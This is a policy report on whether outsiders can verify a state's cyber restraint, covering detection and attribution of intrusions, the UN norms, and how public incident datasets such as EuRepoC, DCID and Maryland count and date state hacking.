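# Measuring state restraint in cyberspace for use in diplomacy

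## How state hacking comes to be known

Governments break into computer systems in other countries to read officials' mail, copy industrial designs, steal money, cause damage, or keep a way in for later. A *cyber operation* is any action by or for a state that enters, disrupts or damages computer systems without permission. An *intrusion* is a successful unauthorised entry into one victim's network, so a single operation can involve hundreds of them. States hack in secret, and the public learns only about the operations that somebody finds and chooses to disclose. This secrecy complicates a current diplomatic idea, rewarding a state for hacking less, for instance by lifting sanctions or easing export controls, because outsiders would need to tell whether its hacking had gone down.

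### What states do and who does it

Spying on other governments is the most familiar kind of cyber operation and the one states object to least. *Assessing Irresponsibility in Cyber Operations* (2025), by the think tank Interface, says that targets largely accept peacetime political espionage. It adds that, according to the Tallinn Manual 2.0, a non-binding scholarly study of how international law applies to cyber operations, customary law does not forbid espionage as such.

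Theft of trade secrets uses the same methods as espionage, but the victim is usually a company and the stolen information goes to the hacking state's own industries. The United States distinguishes between the two, and its 2015 agreement with China rested on that distinction. They can look identical on the victim's network. They differ in who reads the files afterwards, which the victim never finds out. North Korea also steals money outright. The U.S. Intelligence Community (2026) estimates in its annual threat assessment that the country takes $1 billion a year or more through cryptocurrency heists and other financial crime.

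Disruption means wiping data, stopping a service or breaking equipment. It is hard to do secretly, and attackers sometimes do not try to hide it. In March 2026 a group with links to Iran announced that it had erased 200,000 systems at an American medical technology company.

*Pre-positioning* means gaining and keeping access to a system to be able to disrupt it later. The same American assessment attributes it to both China and Russia. Interface considers it often impossible to tell from spying, because an intruder who is already inside can change purpose within the same operation. Malware built for industrial control equipment can suggest pre-positioning, as can a modular design that lets the operators add a data-wiping function. Without such clues, a foothold in a water utility could be for spying or for later disruption.

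The mix of state operations also changes. The security company Recorded Future (2026) judged that state activity in 2025 moved from a primary focus on espionage towards signalling, coercion and disruption. A promise to "hack less" therefore means very little unless it specifies the kind of operation.

The hackers behind state operations vary in how closely they are tied to the state. Chatham House (2026), a London policy institute, puts military and intelligence units closest. Examples are Unit 61398 of the Chinese army and Sandworm, which American prosecutors say is part of the GRU, Russia's military intelligence agency. Such units are legally organs of the state, and their acts count as the state's own. Contractors, criminal gangs that a government tolerates, and volunteers who call themselves patriots have looser ties, and many of them change roles or identities over time. According to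 Interface, some governments only signal what they want, let outsiders hack on their own initiative, and collect the results afterwards.

The use of contractors complicates any promise of restraint. A government could order its uniformed hackers to stop while its contractors carried on, and outsiders would struggle to tell whether that was bad faith or weak control. Interface also notes that competition among contractors may increase the total volume of hacking, an increase that officials need not have ordered.

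### One intrusion, from break-in to database

Suppose that on 3 March a contractor working for one country's intelligence service breaks into a foreign company that makes pumps for waterworks. The contractor uses a tool written largely by an AI model to get through the company's VPN gateway, the device staff use to connect from home. Over the next few weeks, the contractor uses the same tool on 39 other manufacturers. This is an *AI-enabled operation*, one in which an AI model does a material part of the work, such as writing tools or running the attack.

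At this point the contractor may be the only party who knows that anything has happened, a possibility that Egloff (2020) raises in *Contested public attributions of cyber incidents and the role of academia*. If the contractor used an AI model through its developer's own service, someone at the developer might notice the activity in the company's *telemetry*, the data it collects automatically from its customers' devices or its own service. The contractor can remove that chance by choosing an *open-weight model*, whose files are public so that anyone can run it where its developer cannot see.

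Nothing more happens until someone detects the intruder. That may be the pump maker's own staff, a security company whose software runs on its machines, or a government agency that telephones with a warning. *M-Trends 2026* (Kutscher, 2026) summarises the intrusions that Mandiant, Google's incident-response business, investigated in 2025. Victims found the first evidence themselves in 52% of these cases. The median intrusion had gone unnoticed for 14 days, and the median espionage intrusion for 122 days. These figures cover only intrusions that were detected, so the true medians are probably longer.

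If the pump maker takes the median time for espionage cases to detect the break-in, it discovers the contractor on 3 July. Kutscher describes 90 days as the standard period for which companies keep logs, so the pump maker's logs start on 4 April, a month after the break-in. Nobody can tell from them how the contractor got in or what left the network in March. The VPN gateway is of little help, because such devices typically cannot run the monitoring software that companies put on laptops and servers. Investigators may recover the tool, but it is harder to determine whether an AI model wrote it, because finished code need not carry any trace of its author.

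If nine of the 40 manufacturers ever find the intruder, the *detection rate*, the share of intrusions that anyone discovers, is 22.5%. Only the contractor could calculate this rate, because nobody else knows about the other 31 intrusions.

The next step is *attribution*, the judgement that a particular group or state carried out an operation. The pump maker hires a security company, whose analysts compare the malware, the servers that controlled it and the intruder's habits with earlier cases. Intruders complicate this comparison by planting false clues and sharing access. Trend Micro's *Annual APT Report 2025* (2026) describes groups (APT, or "advanced persistent threat", is the industry's name for a skilled and usually state-backed group) that pass on access they have already gained, so the group in the network may not be the one that broke in. The analysts decide that a group they have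 met before was probably responsible and that it probably works for the contractor's government. People who repeat the finding can easily leave out either "probably".

The same hacking group can go by several names. The Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, once listed nine for whoever hacked the Democratic National Committee before the 2016 election, including Fancy Bear, Sofacy and Strontium. If two security companies investigate different manufacturers hacked by the same contractor, they may give the contractor different names, and a careless reader will count two groups.

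A government may reach its own conclusion about who was behind a hack, often from intelligence that it will not publish. Publicly naming a state is then a political decision, which Chatham House distinguishes from the technical finding and from a legal ruling that the state is responsible. The legal test is hard to meet when contractors did the hacking, because the state must generally have instructed, directed or controlled them. Australia's official position, reproduced by the CCDCOE, a NATO-accredited research centre in Tallinn, is that it attributes unlawful cyber activity "in its sole discretion". No outside body can oblige a government to name a state or to explain why it has not.

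Egloff observes that rich organisations can pay for an attribution and that some political targets are visible enough to attract one, but most victims never get an investigation. If the contractor had hacked a village waterworks, the waterworks would probably have reinstalled its server in July and nobody would have looked further.

The pump maker would rather not publish anything, because publishing would show the intruder what the company knows and hurt its reputation. The security company does want to publish. Reports on hacking groups by security companies, AI companies and governments are called *threat intelligence*, and Maschmeyer, Deibert and Lindsay (2020) argue in *A tale of two cybers* that the free reports from security companies are above all marketing. They expected firms to favour unusual techniques, prominent victims and notorious attackers, and to neglect campaigners and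 journalists, who cannot afford the product. Of the 629 commercial reports they collected from 2009 to 2018, 82 discussed a threat to civil society and only 22 made it their main subject. Yet civil society accounted for 21% of the targets in one phishing campaign that researchers tied to APT28, a GRU group, compared with 24% for governments. It is therefore hard to explain the lack of reports on civil society by whom attackers target.

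By these standards, a pump maker is an uninteresting victim, and the case gets published because the AI-written tool is new. Once such tools are common, security companies will have less reason to write about them, so the number of published AI-enabled operations could fall even as the number of actual operations grows.

The security company waits for its clients to clean up their networks and publishes its findings the following February, eleven months after the break-in. The time between an operation's start and its public disclosure is called the *reporting delay*. EuRepoC, a European research consortium, found in its *EU Media Reporting Tracker Oct 2023* that press coverage in the EU came six months after an incident began, on average. Security firms choose which operations to publish, and journalists then choose which of those to cover. *Understanding patterns of cyber conflict coverage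 in media* calls this a "double bias".

Oppenheimer (2024), in *How the process of discovering cyberattacks biases our understanding of cybersecurity*, compared the dates of attacks by or against the governments of the United States, the United Kingdom, Canada, Australia and New Zealand with the dates of the first press reports. The delay depended on whether the attacker was a state, and on whether the attack targeted the secrecy, accuracy or availability of information. Oppenheimer argues that unreported attacks probably resemble the ones that took longest to surface. If so, they are least likely to be the work of non-state groups or attempts to knock a service offline. They would largely be quiet operations by states, which a negotiator would want to count. Oppenheimer therefore doubts that researchers have measured restraint accurately.

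In March, a year after the break-in, a researcher reads the security company's report and adds a row to a dataset. Each row is an *incident*, which may be a single intrusion or a campaign against many victims. In this case, forty intrusions led to nine discoveries, which the dataset counts as one incident. The researcher also has to decide whether to date it by the break-in, the discovery or the publication, which fall across two calendar years.

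Datasets may count the same events differently or leave them out. *Quantifying Cyber Conflict* (Schulze 2022) describes long debates among the builders of one dataset about what to include. They settled on operations that had drawn a government response or entered political debate, had hit political targets, or had done serious damage. Under these criteria, forty little-noticed thefts from manufacturers might not qualify until a minister complained about them, and the coders would then revise their earlier records. The Council on Foreign Relations warns that its *Cyber Operations Tracker* over-reports incidents in countries where English is widely spoken, and that intelligence agencies and private firms probably hold the most complete data and may keep them private.

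### Tying a reward to conduct

Conditional diplomacy makes what one state receives depend on what another does. It has four parts: a promise to change specified conduct, a measure of whether the conduct has changed, a reward that depends on the measure, and a way to withdraw the reward if the conduct resumes.

The aim is *restraint*, a state's choice to do less of a specified kind of cyber operation than it otherwise would. Thefts may also fall without any government holding back, for example if the pump maker's intruder goes bankrupt or manufacturers everywhere replace their VPN gateways. Officials cannot observe a state's choice, so they rely on *indicators*, observable evidence of how much a state is hacking, such as a yearly count of incidents. They compare these with a *baseline*, the level of activity before the promise. They also have to watch for *displacement*, where a state moves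 its activity to other targets, units or tools so that the measured quantity falls while the total does not.

Under such a deal, the contractor's government in the invented case promises to stop stealing trade secrets from private companies from 1 January, and the other side agrees to review the evidence on 31 December and ease its export controls if the thefts have stopped. The break-in of 3 March violates the promise. On the day of the review, only the pump maker, its security company and perhaps a few officials know about it. It is in no public report or dataset, so reviewers who relied on those would find no violations, and the export controls would be eased. The report comes out the following February. Whether the mistake can then be corrected depends on the reward, since a government can reimpose sanctions but cannot get back advanced chips that have already shipped.

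Most thinking about consequences in this field concerns punishment. *Competition and Restraint in Cyberspace* (Mazarr, Frederick et al., 2022), a RAND Corporation study, treats attribution as a key requirement for punishing states that break the rules, and warns that much of the behaviour in question is hard to observe. Rewarding restraint requires more evidence. A government can justify a sanction with one operation that it can attribute to one state, but to justify a reward it needs grounds for believing that there were no operations it failed to detect.

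The evidence is even thinner for AI-enabled operations. *How Durable is Our Visibility into AI Cyberattacks?* (2026) traces current knowledge to a few sources: two test environments that models have almost mastered, occasional incident reports from security companies, and AI developers' counts of the vulnerabilities their newest models have found. Even these sources may deteriorate. Security professionals also emphasise different things. Kutscher did not consider 2025 a year in which breaches were the direct result of AI, while Trend Micro described some state-aligned groups deploying semi-autonomous attack components that year. Both can be right, but a baseline for 2025 would look very different depending on which account it used.

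Are the available measures good enough to justify rewarding a state for cutting its AI-enabled operations? Could a state fake the cut?

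## Choosing which promises and norms to measure against

A promise of restraint can limit how many intrusions a state carries out, which targets it attacks, why it hacks, or how it hacks. The choice of limit determines what evidence reviewers will need to decide whether the state has earned its reward. The table ranks these four kinds of promise from easiest to hardest for outsiders to check. Its last column applies each to the invented contractor who used a largely AI-written tool to break into a pump maker and 39 other manufacturers.

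| Promise | What someone must observe | Who could observe it | Did the contractor break it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Target: no attacks on hospitals, power grids or waterworks | Which organisation the intruder entered or disrupted | The victim, and the public if a service stops | No, unless the promise also covers suppliers |
| Volume: fewer intrusions than before | Every intrusion, or a steady share of them | The hacking state in full; security companies among their own customers | The contractor added 40 intrusions, of which outsiders can count nine |
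| Purpose: no theft for commercial gain | Who received the stolen files and how they used them | The hacking state, and any foreign spies watching the recipients | Yes if a rival manufacturer got the designs, no if only the army did |
| Means: no AI-enabled operations | How the intruder made the tools and ran the attack | The AI developer, if the intruder used its service | Yes, but investigators may never be able to show it |

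### Why targets are easiest to check and AI use hardest

Promises to avoid certain targets come first because the victim is clear once an intrusion is found. Someone who finds an intruder in a water utility knows the target without having to guess at motives or reconstruct the tools. These promises also cover a limited set of places, which defenders can watch more closely than every company in the country. Disruption is easier to notice than spying, since a hospital that cannot admit patients ends up on the news, while an intruder who only reads its files may go unnoticed for months.

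Disputes are typically over which sites belong on the list of critical infrastructure. Interface points out that German law designates only some hospitals as critical, so an attacker could cripple a small one and claim to have respected the German definition, even if patients died. Governments consider the designation their own decision, and many do not publish it. The parties to a deal could write their own list, but it would also help attackers by showing which sites each country most wants to protect.

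Volume is harder to measure because only the hacking state knows the total. Outsiders could still follow the trend if the detection rate stayed constant, but they would have to agree on what to count. Louise Marie Hurel describes a typical problem in *The Rules of the Road in Cyberspace, 10 Years Later* (2025), a set of short essays from the Royal United Services Institute, a London think tank. In summer 2025, Chinese state-linked and non-state hackers used a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint software to enter hundreds of organisations. The two sides could disagree over whether this was one operation or hundreds, and over which of the intruders worked for the state.

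To check a promise about the purpose of theft, reviewers must find the thefts, as they would for a promise about volume, and then learn what became of the stolen files. The 2015 agreement between the United States and China, which ruled out stealing trade secrets for commercial advantage, ran into this difficulty. James Lewis, who advised the UN's expert group that year, writes in RUSI's *UN Norms* (2026) that both governments accepted spying on companies for national security, but China held that stealing purely commercial technology to build up its industrial base also served national security. On that view, a pump maker's designs are a legitimate target, and even perfect evidence about who received them would not settle whether China had broken its promise.

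A promise not to use AI comes last, since an intruder with an open-weight model can usually hide its use from everyone else. AI use is also a matter of degree, so borderline cases will be common, such as when the contractor writes a tool by hand and asks a model to fix one bug, or has a model polish the English of a fraudulent email. A reviewer could rarely prove a breach, and an innocent government could not prove that it had kept the promise. The promise would also leave the state free to break into more companies without AI. Interface objects instead to hackers deploying AI-written code without a thorough review, since they may not understand how it will behave. Outsiders could observe some results of that carelessness, such as malware spreading beyond its target.

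Whichever definition negotiators choose, a promise to stop is easier to check than a promise to do less. Checking a reduction requires a baseline and a reliable count, whereas one confirmed case shows that a state has not stopped. Mazarr and colleagues favour absolute rules because, in their review of norms from other fields, the ones that spread tended to be simple and tied to human welfare. They propose starting with three bans. One protects critical infrastructure outright, and another does the same for elections and political processes. The third protects the core systems of the internet, but only from intentional and substantial damage.

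The promises that are easiest to check may be worth the least. Interface knows of no cyber operation that anyone has publicly and directly linked to a death or injury. A state that promised not to kill anyone by hacking would very probably keep its word, but it would give up almost nothing. A promise deserves a reward only if the state would otherwise have been likely to do what it promised not to do.

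### The eleven UN norms

Negotiators looking for wording that the other side has already accepted usually start with the United Nations. In June 2015, experts from 20 states, including the United States, China and Russia, agreed on eleven voluntary norms for how states should use information and communications technologies. The General Assembly later called on all member states to be guided by them. The experts wrote in the United Nations' *Report of the Group of Governmental Experts* (2015) that such norms let others "assess the activities and intentions of States", so they meant the norms to be used to judge states' conduct. The table paraphrases all eleven and marks those that describe conduct an outsider might observe.

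| Norm | What a state should do | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| (a) | Cooperate on measures to make the use of these technologies more stable and secure | Cooperation |
| (b) | Consider all relevant information after an incident, including the difficulty of attribution | Policy |
| (c) | Not knowingly let others use its territory for internationally wrongful acts | **Observable conduct**, in part |
| (d) | Exchange information and help to prosecute terrorist and criminal use | Cooperation |
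| (e) | Respect UN resolutions on privacy and human rights online | Policy, mostly at home |
| (f) | Not conduct or knowingly support activity that breaches its international obligations and intentionally damages critical infrastructure or impairs its service to the public | **Observable conduct** |
| (g) | Protect its own critical infrastructure | Policy |
| (h) | Respond to appropriate requests for help from a state under attack | Cooperation |
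| (i) | Keep supply chains trustworthy and try to prevent the spread of malicious tools | Policy |
| (j) | Encourage people to report software vulnerabilities responsibly | Policy |
| (k) | Not harm another state's authorised emergency response teams, or use its own for malicious activity | **Observable conduct**, in part |

Only norms (c), (f) and (k) forbid conduct directly related to hacking. Joe Devanny of King's College London singles out the same three in *Two (or Too Many) Cheers for UN Cyber Diplomacy?* (2025), and thinks states flout them so routinely that it undermines confidence in the whole exercise. The other eight norms concern laws, institutions and helpfulness, so a state could follow them all while its intelligence service hacked as much as ever. Norm (h) is a partial exception, because requests for help and the replies leave a record that two governments can compare.

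Even the three prohibitions are hard to apply. Under norm (c), an accuser has to show that a government knew what was happening on its territory. The experts warned, in a passage in the UN Institute for Disarmament Research (UNIDIR) database, that an attack's origin in a country may not be enough to attribute it to that country. Norm (k) is easiest to apply to attacks on response teams, because there are few such teams and governments authorise them. It is much harder to see from outside whether a state misuses its own team.

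Norm (f) matters most for diplomacy, but it applies only when the activity is contrary to international law, the damage is intentional, and the victim counts as critical infrastructure. According to Khotcholava (2026), in *The future of international law in cyberspace needs more diverse voices*, only 37 states have published a position on how international law applies in cyberspace.

In terms of the four definitions, norms (f) and (k) protect targets, and none of the eleven norms limits the volume of hacking, theft for commercial gain or the use of AI. Lewis attributes part of this gap to UN negotiators, who routinely leave espionage out because the major powers will not discuss it. He adds that the norms were written before AI became a concern.

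### The UN forum up to 2026

The wording of the eleven norms has not changed since 2015, though another expert group explained them further in its report (United Nations, 2021). The talks then moved to a working group open to every member state, which met from 2021 to 2025. *Rules, norms and principles of responsible State behaviour* (Kastelic, 2026) describes how a disagreement about priorities came to dominate its later sessions. Most states wanted to carry out the existing norms, while a smaller group, including Russia, Iran and Cuba, pressed for new norms or a binding treaty. No state openly opposed the eleven norms, but proposals for new ones, including some on AI, did not win enough support to enter the final report.

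The working group ended in July 2025 by agreeing on a permanent successor, the Global Mechanism. At its first organisational session, in March 2026, Russia disputed how the chair had been nominated, according to Digital Watch's *UN kicks off Global Mechanism on ICT security, road ahead murky*. At the first full session, from 20 to 24 July, Russia again called for legally binding agreements, according to *Substantive work of the UN Global Mechanism has commenced* (2026) by NAMIB, a Russian information-security association.

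AI came up repeatedly at the July session. UNIDIR's *Global Mechanism on ICTs in the Context of International Security* reports that delegations described AI as a force multiplier that finds vulnerabilities automatically and lets less-resourced attackers do more. It also records a request not to duplicate the UN's separate talks on AI. The Mechanism takes every decision by consensus (Digital Watch, *3rd meeting of the organisational session of the Global Mechanism*), so a single state can block a norm. RSIS (2026), a research school in Singapore, expects progress on norms to be "painfully incremental, if any". A norm on AI-enabled operations therefore looks unlikely soon, and a government that wants a promise about AI-enabled hacking in the next few years will have to negotiate its own text.

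### Who assesses compliance, and what they assess

States do much of the existing assessment themselves. In 2021 UN members recommended that states survey their own efforts to carry out the norms, and UNIDIR hosts a model questionnaire for these surveys. Participation is voluntary. Kastelic cites a document that Russia submitted to the working group, a review of whether Russian legislation complies with the norms. Such a review could be accurate and still contain nothing about what the GRU's hackers did that year.

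The working group's chair also drafted a checklist of practical actions for each norm, based partly on one from the Association of Southeast Asian Nations. The draft had wide support, but negotiators dropped it from the final report in 2025 in a compromise over language on new norms, and the Global Mechanism inherited it unfinished. Lewis considers the checklist undemanding, since one of its actions is acknowledging receipt of a message.

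RUSI's country studies are more detailed, but they address a different question, which is how each state understands responsibility. For the *Global Compendium on Responsible Cyber Behaviour*, RUSI's researchers held 11 workshops, conducted interviews and reviewed the literature on countries in five regions. They examined institutions, laws, cooperation agreements and responses to major incidents. The Australian Strategic Policy Institute (ASPI) took a similar approach to Cambodia, Fiji, India, Indonesia, Japan, Pakistan and Taiwan in *Responsible Cyber Behaviour in the Indo-Pacific*. Its editors, Priyandita and Hurel (2025), found that domestic policies and practices lacked the agreed standards that would let governments internalise the idea of responsibility.

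None of this amounts to a score for hacking. RUSI's *Responsible Cyber Behaviour* page lists developing indicators for different dimensions of responsible behaviour as one of the project's aims. Britain's Foreign Office funds the work, and a state that received a poor rating would surely cite that funding to dispute the rating.

In RUSI's *New Ways to Frame Responsible Cyber Behaviour Beyond the UN*, Hurel reports that most states avoid naming culprits in public, preferring to condemn bad behaviour in general terms and respond through discreet diplomatic and technical measures. A count of public accusations will therefore miss many of the breaches that governments know about, and will mostly reflect the habits of the few states that accuse others openly.

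Interface comes closest to assessing conduct. Its seven "red flags" mark operations that it considers irresponsible outside armed conflict: causing injury or death, inflicting widespread psychological harm, interfering in domestic politics, causing physical disruption, pre-positioning to disrupt civilian life, preparing a military battleground, and losing control of an operation. To compile them, Interface formed a working group of 38 practitioners and researchers, conducted 34 interviews with members, ran a survey with 29 respondents and held a two-day workshop in Berlin. The draft was reviewed by 26 people, along with some outsiders.

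The flags apply to individual operations, and each comes with examples where Interface found any. The examples for physical disruption include a blackout that cut power to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine and the sabotage of Iran's nuclear centrifuges. Interface concentrated on Chinese campaigns, but its examples also include malware in Russia's power grid, so the flags do not apply only to the West's rivals.

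The flags have two weaknesses as a measure of restraint. A reviewer can apply them only to operations that someone has discovered and attributed, so a state that hides its hacking well will look more restrained than a clumsy one. Interface also gives all seven equal weight and sets few numerical thresholds, so a reviewer can't tell whether a state with three flags one year and two the next has improved. The test for psychological harm, for example, depends partly on how much an operation frightens people, which varies with press coverage.

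### Scoring norm (f) for one state

A real accusation shows the gap between these methods most clearly. American officials say that Chinese state hackers, in a campaign known as Volt Typhoon, gained access to American energy, water and wastewater systems. To conclude that China broke norm (f), a reviewer would have to answer yes to five questions.

1. **Did the operation happen?** Very probably. At the UN in February 2025 the United States condemned China's "wide-scale pre-positioning" on infrastructure networks. China's delegate, in the exchange that RUSI's collection quotes, responded by asking whether the United States could promise that it had never done the same.
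2. **Did China conduct or knowingly support it?** Probably. The American intelligence agencies say so, but they are also the accuser's agencies.
3. **Was the target critical infrastructure?** Yes, by almost any definition of the term.
4. **Did it intentionally damage the infrastructure or impair its service?** On the public account, no. Interface concludes that the only possible aim was later disruption, which means that the harm had not yet occurred. A reviewer could count the cost of removing the intruders as impairment, but that would stretch the words.
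5. **Did it breach China's obligations under international law?** Nobody has settled this. Interface thinks that such access may amount to a threat of force, and other lawyers could reasonably disagree.

Three of the five answers are yes or probably, one is no and one is unknown. Since the norm requires all five, the result is "no breach established". Under Interface's flags, the same facts are a clear case of pre-positioning for civilian disruption. A survey of implementation would not cover them, and China could answer the questions on norm (g) by describing how it protects its own infrastructure.

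A government that wanted to reward China for staying out of American water systems therefore could not rely on norm (f), because China might already count as compliant with it. Lewis suggests a new norm under which states would "refrain in peacetime from placing malware" on other countries' infrastructure for later disruption. That is better, but an intruder who logs in with stolen passwords may place no malware, and "for later disruption" brings back the problem of purpose. A ban on unauthorised access to the control systems of named utilities would avoid both problems, but the United States would have to decide whether it could accept the same ban.

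### What the assessments are good for

The UN norms still give governments a shared vocabulary for complaints. Hurel notes in RUSI's collection that France and Czechia have both cited them when publicly attributing operations, and she thinks UN diplomacy makes progress by building up such agreed references. Mazarr and colleagues add that norms can influence even a state whose leaders reject them, because they shape what other governments and the public expect. *The pervasive informality of the international cybersecurity regime* similarly argues that non-binding agreements can affect what states expect of one another. If that is right, a state that endorsed norm (f) faces some consequences when others catch it breaking the norm, even if nobody can punish it.

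Suppose a government promises to stop all intrusions by people working for it. A law against freelance hacking, an agency that supervises contractors and an official who answers foreign complaints would be some evidence that it *could* keep that promise. A survey can establish whether these exist before any reward is on offer, but it cannot show that the government used its powers.

The main objection is that nobody rules on breaches. Lewis calls the lack of accountability the chief problem for cyber norms. He considers an international inspectorate, like the one for nuclear energy, technically difficult and politically unacceptable. The Global Mechanism cannot rule on breaches while it works by consensus, because the accused state could block the finding. Lewis would like the Security Council to play a larger part, but the United States, China and Russia each hold a veto there.

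Devanny doubts that the embarrassment of public blame restrains anyone much. He also thinks the norms may record what diplomats call acceptable, while soldiers and spies in the same government act differently. This is a serious problem for self-assessment, because the people who fill in the survey may not know what their government's hackers are doing.

Lewis offers one encouraging precedent, the Missile Technology Control Regime, in which states voluntarily limit missile exports and check on one another through shared intelligence. Members have very rarely breached it, which he attributes to their common view of the danger. The two sides of a hacking deal would lack that common view, since each is usually the other's target.

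A conditional deal does not need a world court, however, because the government offering the reward decides whether to grant it. The deal does need criteria that both sides accepted in advance, and the accused state needs a chance to respond before that government decides. Reviewers would have the best chance of checking a promise that named the protected utilities, banned access as well as damage, and covered contractors as well as uniformed hackers. Such a promise would protect those utilities but give the pump maker no added protection.

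## Counting incidents from public datasets

Checking even a promise to stay out of a few named utilities requires a record of how often intruders got into them before. Public incident datasets are the obvious source because both governments can discuss the same data without revealing secrets.

Five public datasets matter most for state hacking. EuRepoC, a European consortium led by Heidelberg University, produces the *Global Dataset of Cyber Incidents*. American academics, several of them at military colleges, compile the Dyadic Cyber Incident and Campaign Data (DCID) and describe its second version in the Modern War Institute's *Tracking Competition in Cyberspace*. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR) runs the tracker mentioned earlier, and the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, keeps a running list called *Significant Cyber Incidents*. The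 largest dataset is the University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database. Harry, Entrikin and Lucyshyn explain its current design in *The University of Maryland's Cyber Events Database 2.0*.

*Cyber Threats and Crisis Early Warning* (Riedl and Runge, 2025) compares three of the five datasets as of May 2025. The CFR tracker had 917 entries, EuRepoC 3,414 and Maryland 14,557. All three teams work from public reports of incidents worldwide, so the gap comes mostly from their rules for counting incidents.

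### What gets into each one

| Dataset | Inclusion rule | One entry stands for | Size and years | Updates | Attribution |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EuRepoC | Publicly reported breaches with a political dimension and, since February 2023, any against critical infrastructure | An incident, often with several victims | 3,416 in version 1.3, for 2000–2024 | Daily, with fixed versions now and then | Coders record each accusation separately |
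| DCID | Operations between rival states | An operation, which may contain many attacks | 433 in version 2.0, for 2000–2020 | Occasional new versions | Coders rely on public attributions |
| CFR tracker | Publicly known operations with a suspected state sponsor | An operation or campaign | 917 in May 2025, from 2005 on | Quarterly in principle, but the website's timeline ends in 2023 | Staff name a suspected sponsor |
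| CSIS list | Attacks on governments, defence and high-tech firms, or crimes costing over $1 million | A short news summary | From 2006 on, with no stated total | As staff learn of incidents | Staff repeat what the news reports said |
| Maryland | Attacks with an identifiable victim and a visible effect | Usually one victim organisation | 16,382 in early 2026, from 2014 on | Monthly | Staff copy it from the source without checking |

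EuRepoC's software scans more than 220 sources and 600 Twitter accounts a day, and specialists in politics, law and IT forensics then code each case on 60 variables. Under the rules in EuRepoC's *Methodology*, an incident is political if it hit a state or political body, if a state or a political motive was behind it, or if someone publicly made it a political issue. These criteria are wider than those Schulze described at the launch in 2022. The pump-maker case would meet them as soon as the security company tied the contractor to a government. According to the EuRepoC (2023) codebook, a failed operation counts only if the intruder got inside the network at some point.

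EuRepoC's most useful feature for a negotiator is that it lists attributions in a separate file, so a reviewer can distinguish those made by governments from those made by companies. Another file has one row per incident, and a third lists the victims. A fourth is arranged by pairs of states, so adding up its rows counts some incidents several times.

DCID covers only operations between pairs of rival states. It leaves out criminals and other non-state hackers, although it marks operations that a third party started. Each entry is backed by a news article and, since version 2.0, a technical report. DCID lists more American operations than other datasets do, which is useful in bargaining between rivals because the other side will surely ask whether its own complaints count. However, its compilers admit that people working for the American government contributed and that they can only moderate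 the resulting bias. The data stop in 2020, so DCID can help describe past operations but cannot supply a baseline for a new agreement.

CFR's staff built their tracker from older lists, including the CSIS list and a logbook kept by the security company Kaspersky, and then added newer disclosures. If CFR and CSIS both record an operation, CFR's record may be a copy of CSIS's. Staff also change the suspected sponsor when the evidence changes. The 2015 attack on the French broadcaster TV5 Monde first looked like the work of a terrorist group, but months later it emerged that French intelligence suspected Russia. When Segal and Fairman announced the additions for early 2020 in *New Entries in the CFR Cyber Operations Tracker*, they had also modified some older entries.

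The CSIS list does not code its incidents, and its rule for including them is loose. A 2016 copy of *Significant Cyber Incidents Since 2006* included the statement that "significance is in the eye of the beholder". The 2025 edition described the focus as state actions, espionage and attacks with losses above $1 million, but the current page has returned to the older wording.

The CSIS list has three entries for May 2026, four for June, five for July, eight for August and 13 for September. State-linked operations, which are what matter for a deal, fell from at least three in August to one clear case in September, a Chinese phishing campaign against experts on AI policy. The other September entries include a leak from the Tokyo metro's loyalty programme, a British warning about academic collaborations with China, and three reports of AI agents misbehaving on other people's systems. The list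 is therefore useful for finding cases but not for counting them.

Maryland's database is the most systematic on victims but the weakest on espionage. Criminals account for 74.5% of its events from 2014 to 2025 and hacktivists, who hack for a political cause, for 13.2%, so states account for at most an eighth. Harry and colleagues exclude unsuccessful intrusions and anything without a discernible real-world effect. A coder could therefore reasonably leave out a case in which an intruder has got into a waterworks' systems but is still waiting to act.

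### The same campaign, counted five ways

In the invented example, the contractor broke into 40 manufacturers and nine of them found out. EuRepoC's main file would have one row for this. Its victim file could have up to nine, if the security company's report described the victims in enough detail. The CFR tracker would have one entry, and DCID would have one if the two countries were rivals. Maryland could have nine, but its coders need an identifiable victim and security companies usually withhold their clients' names, so it could just as easily have none.

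Suppose that the next year the contractor carries out three unrelated break-ins, each at a single manufacturer, and all three victims go public. A dataset of campaigns would show the contractor's hacking tripling, from one campaign to three, while a dataset of victims that had recorded all nine in the first year would show it falling by two-thirds, from nine victims to three.

Datasets also disagree about who did it. Riedl and Runge compared entries for three real attacks in EuRepoC and Maryland:

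| Attack | EuRepoC | Maryland |
|---|---|---|
| US agency websites, December 2019 | Iranian units | Iranian units |
| India's power grid, November 2020 | Unknown | RedEcho, from China |
| Ukrainian government websites, February 2021 | Russian hackers | No actor assigned |

China's total for 2020 is one higher in Maryland's data than in EuRepoC's because of the Indian case, and Russia's total for 2021 is one higher in EuRepoC's. A promise about critical infrastructure would forbid an attack on a power grid, so in the Indian case the choice of dataset alone would determine whether China was counted as breaking it.

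Matching entries across datasets is difficult, partly because the recorded dates can be wrong. Riedl and Runge first tried to pair incidents in EuRepoC, Maryland and the CFR tracker by their start dates and got no matches. When a news report gives no date for the attack, Maryland's staff enter the date of the report (Harry, Gallagher and colleagues, *Cyber Events Database Codebook*, 2026). *Forecasting Cybersecurity Incidents Using Geopolitical Data and Large Language Models* (2026) describes a check of 48 Maryland records against the underlying articles. The dates were right in 37 records (77.1%), and in 44 after the researchers added dates from a second database.

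### What the press misses, and how late it is

All five datasets depend on published information. EuRepoC's database draws on security companies, governments and social media as well as news outlets. EuRepoC's *EU Media Reporting Tracker* compares the incidents in this database with those covered by a set of European news outlets. Since January 2023, these outlets have reported only 6% of the incidents, and 12% of those with victims in the EU.

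Press coverage is also skewed toward denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website with traffic until it stops responding. They made up 30% of the incidents in the press and 15% of those in the database. These attacks are easy to notice and rarely do much damage. A state that stopped attacking websites but kept stealing files would look much more restrained in the press than it was.

Incidents also reach the news late. In the tracker, the average gap between the start of an incident and its coverage is now eight months, and the longest is nine years. Attacks that wipe data or block a website come to light much sooner.

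Formal accusations can take longer still. Hackers from a Russian military intelligence unit broke into three Estonian ministries in November 2020, and Estonia publicly blamed them in September 2024. Bund, Bendiek and Hemmelskamp mention the case in EuRepoC's *2024 Cyber Activity Balance*, but they find that the average time from break-in to public attribution has fallen every year since 2020, partly because criminals and hacktivists advertise their own attacks. Faster attribution biases comparisons between years, because a recent year looks busier than an earlier one did after the same amount of time. Statistical methods can correct raw counts for some of the delay.

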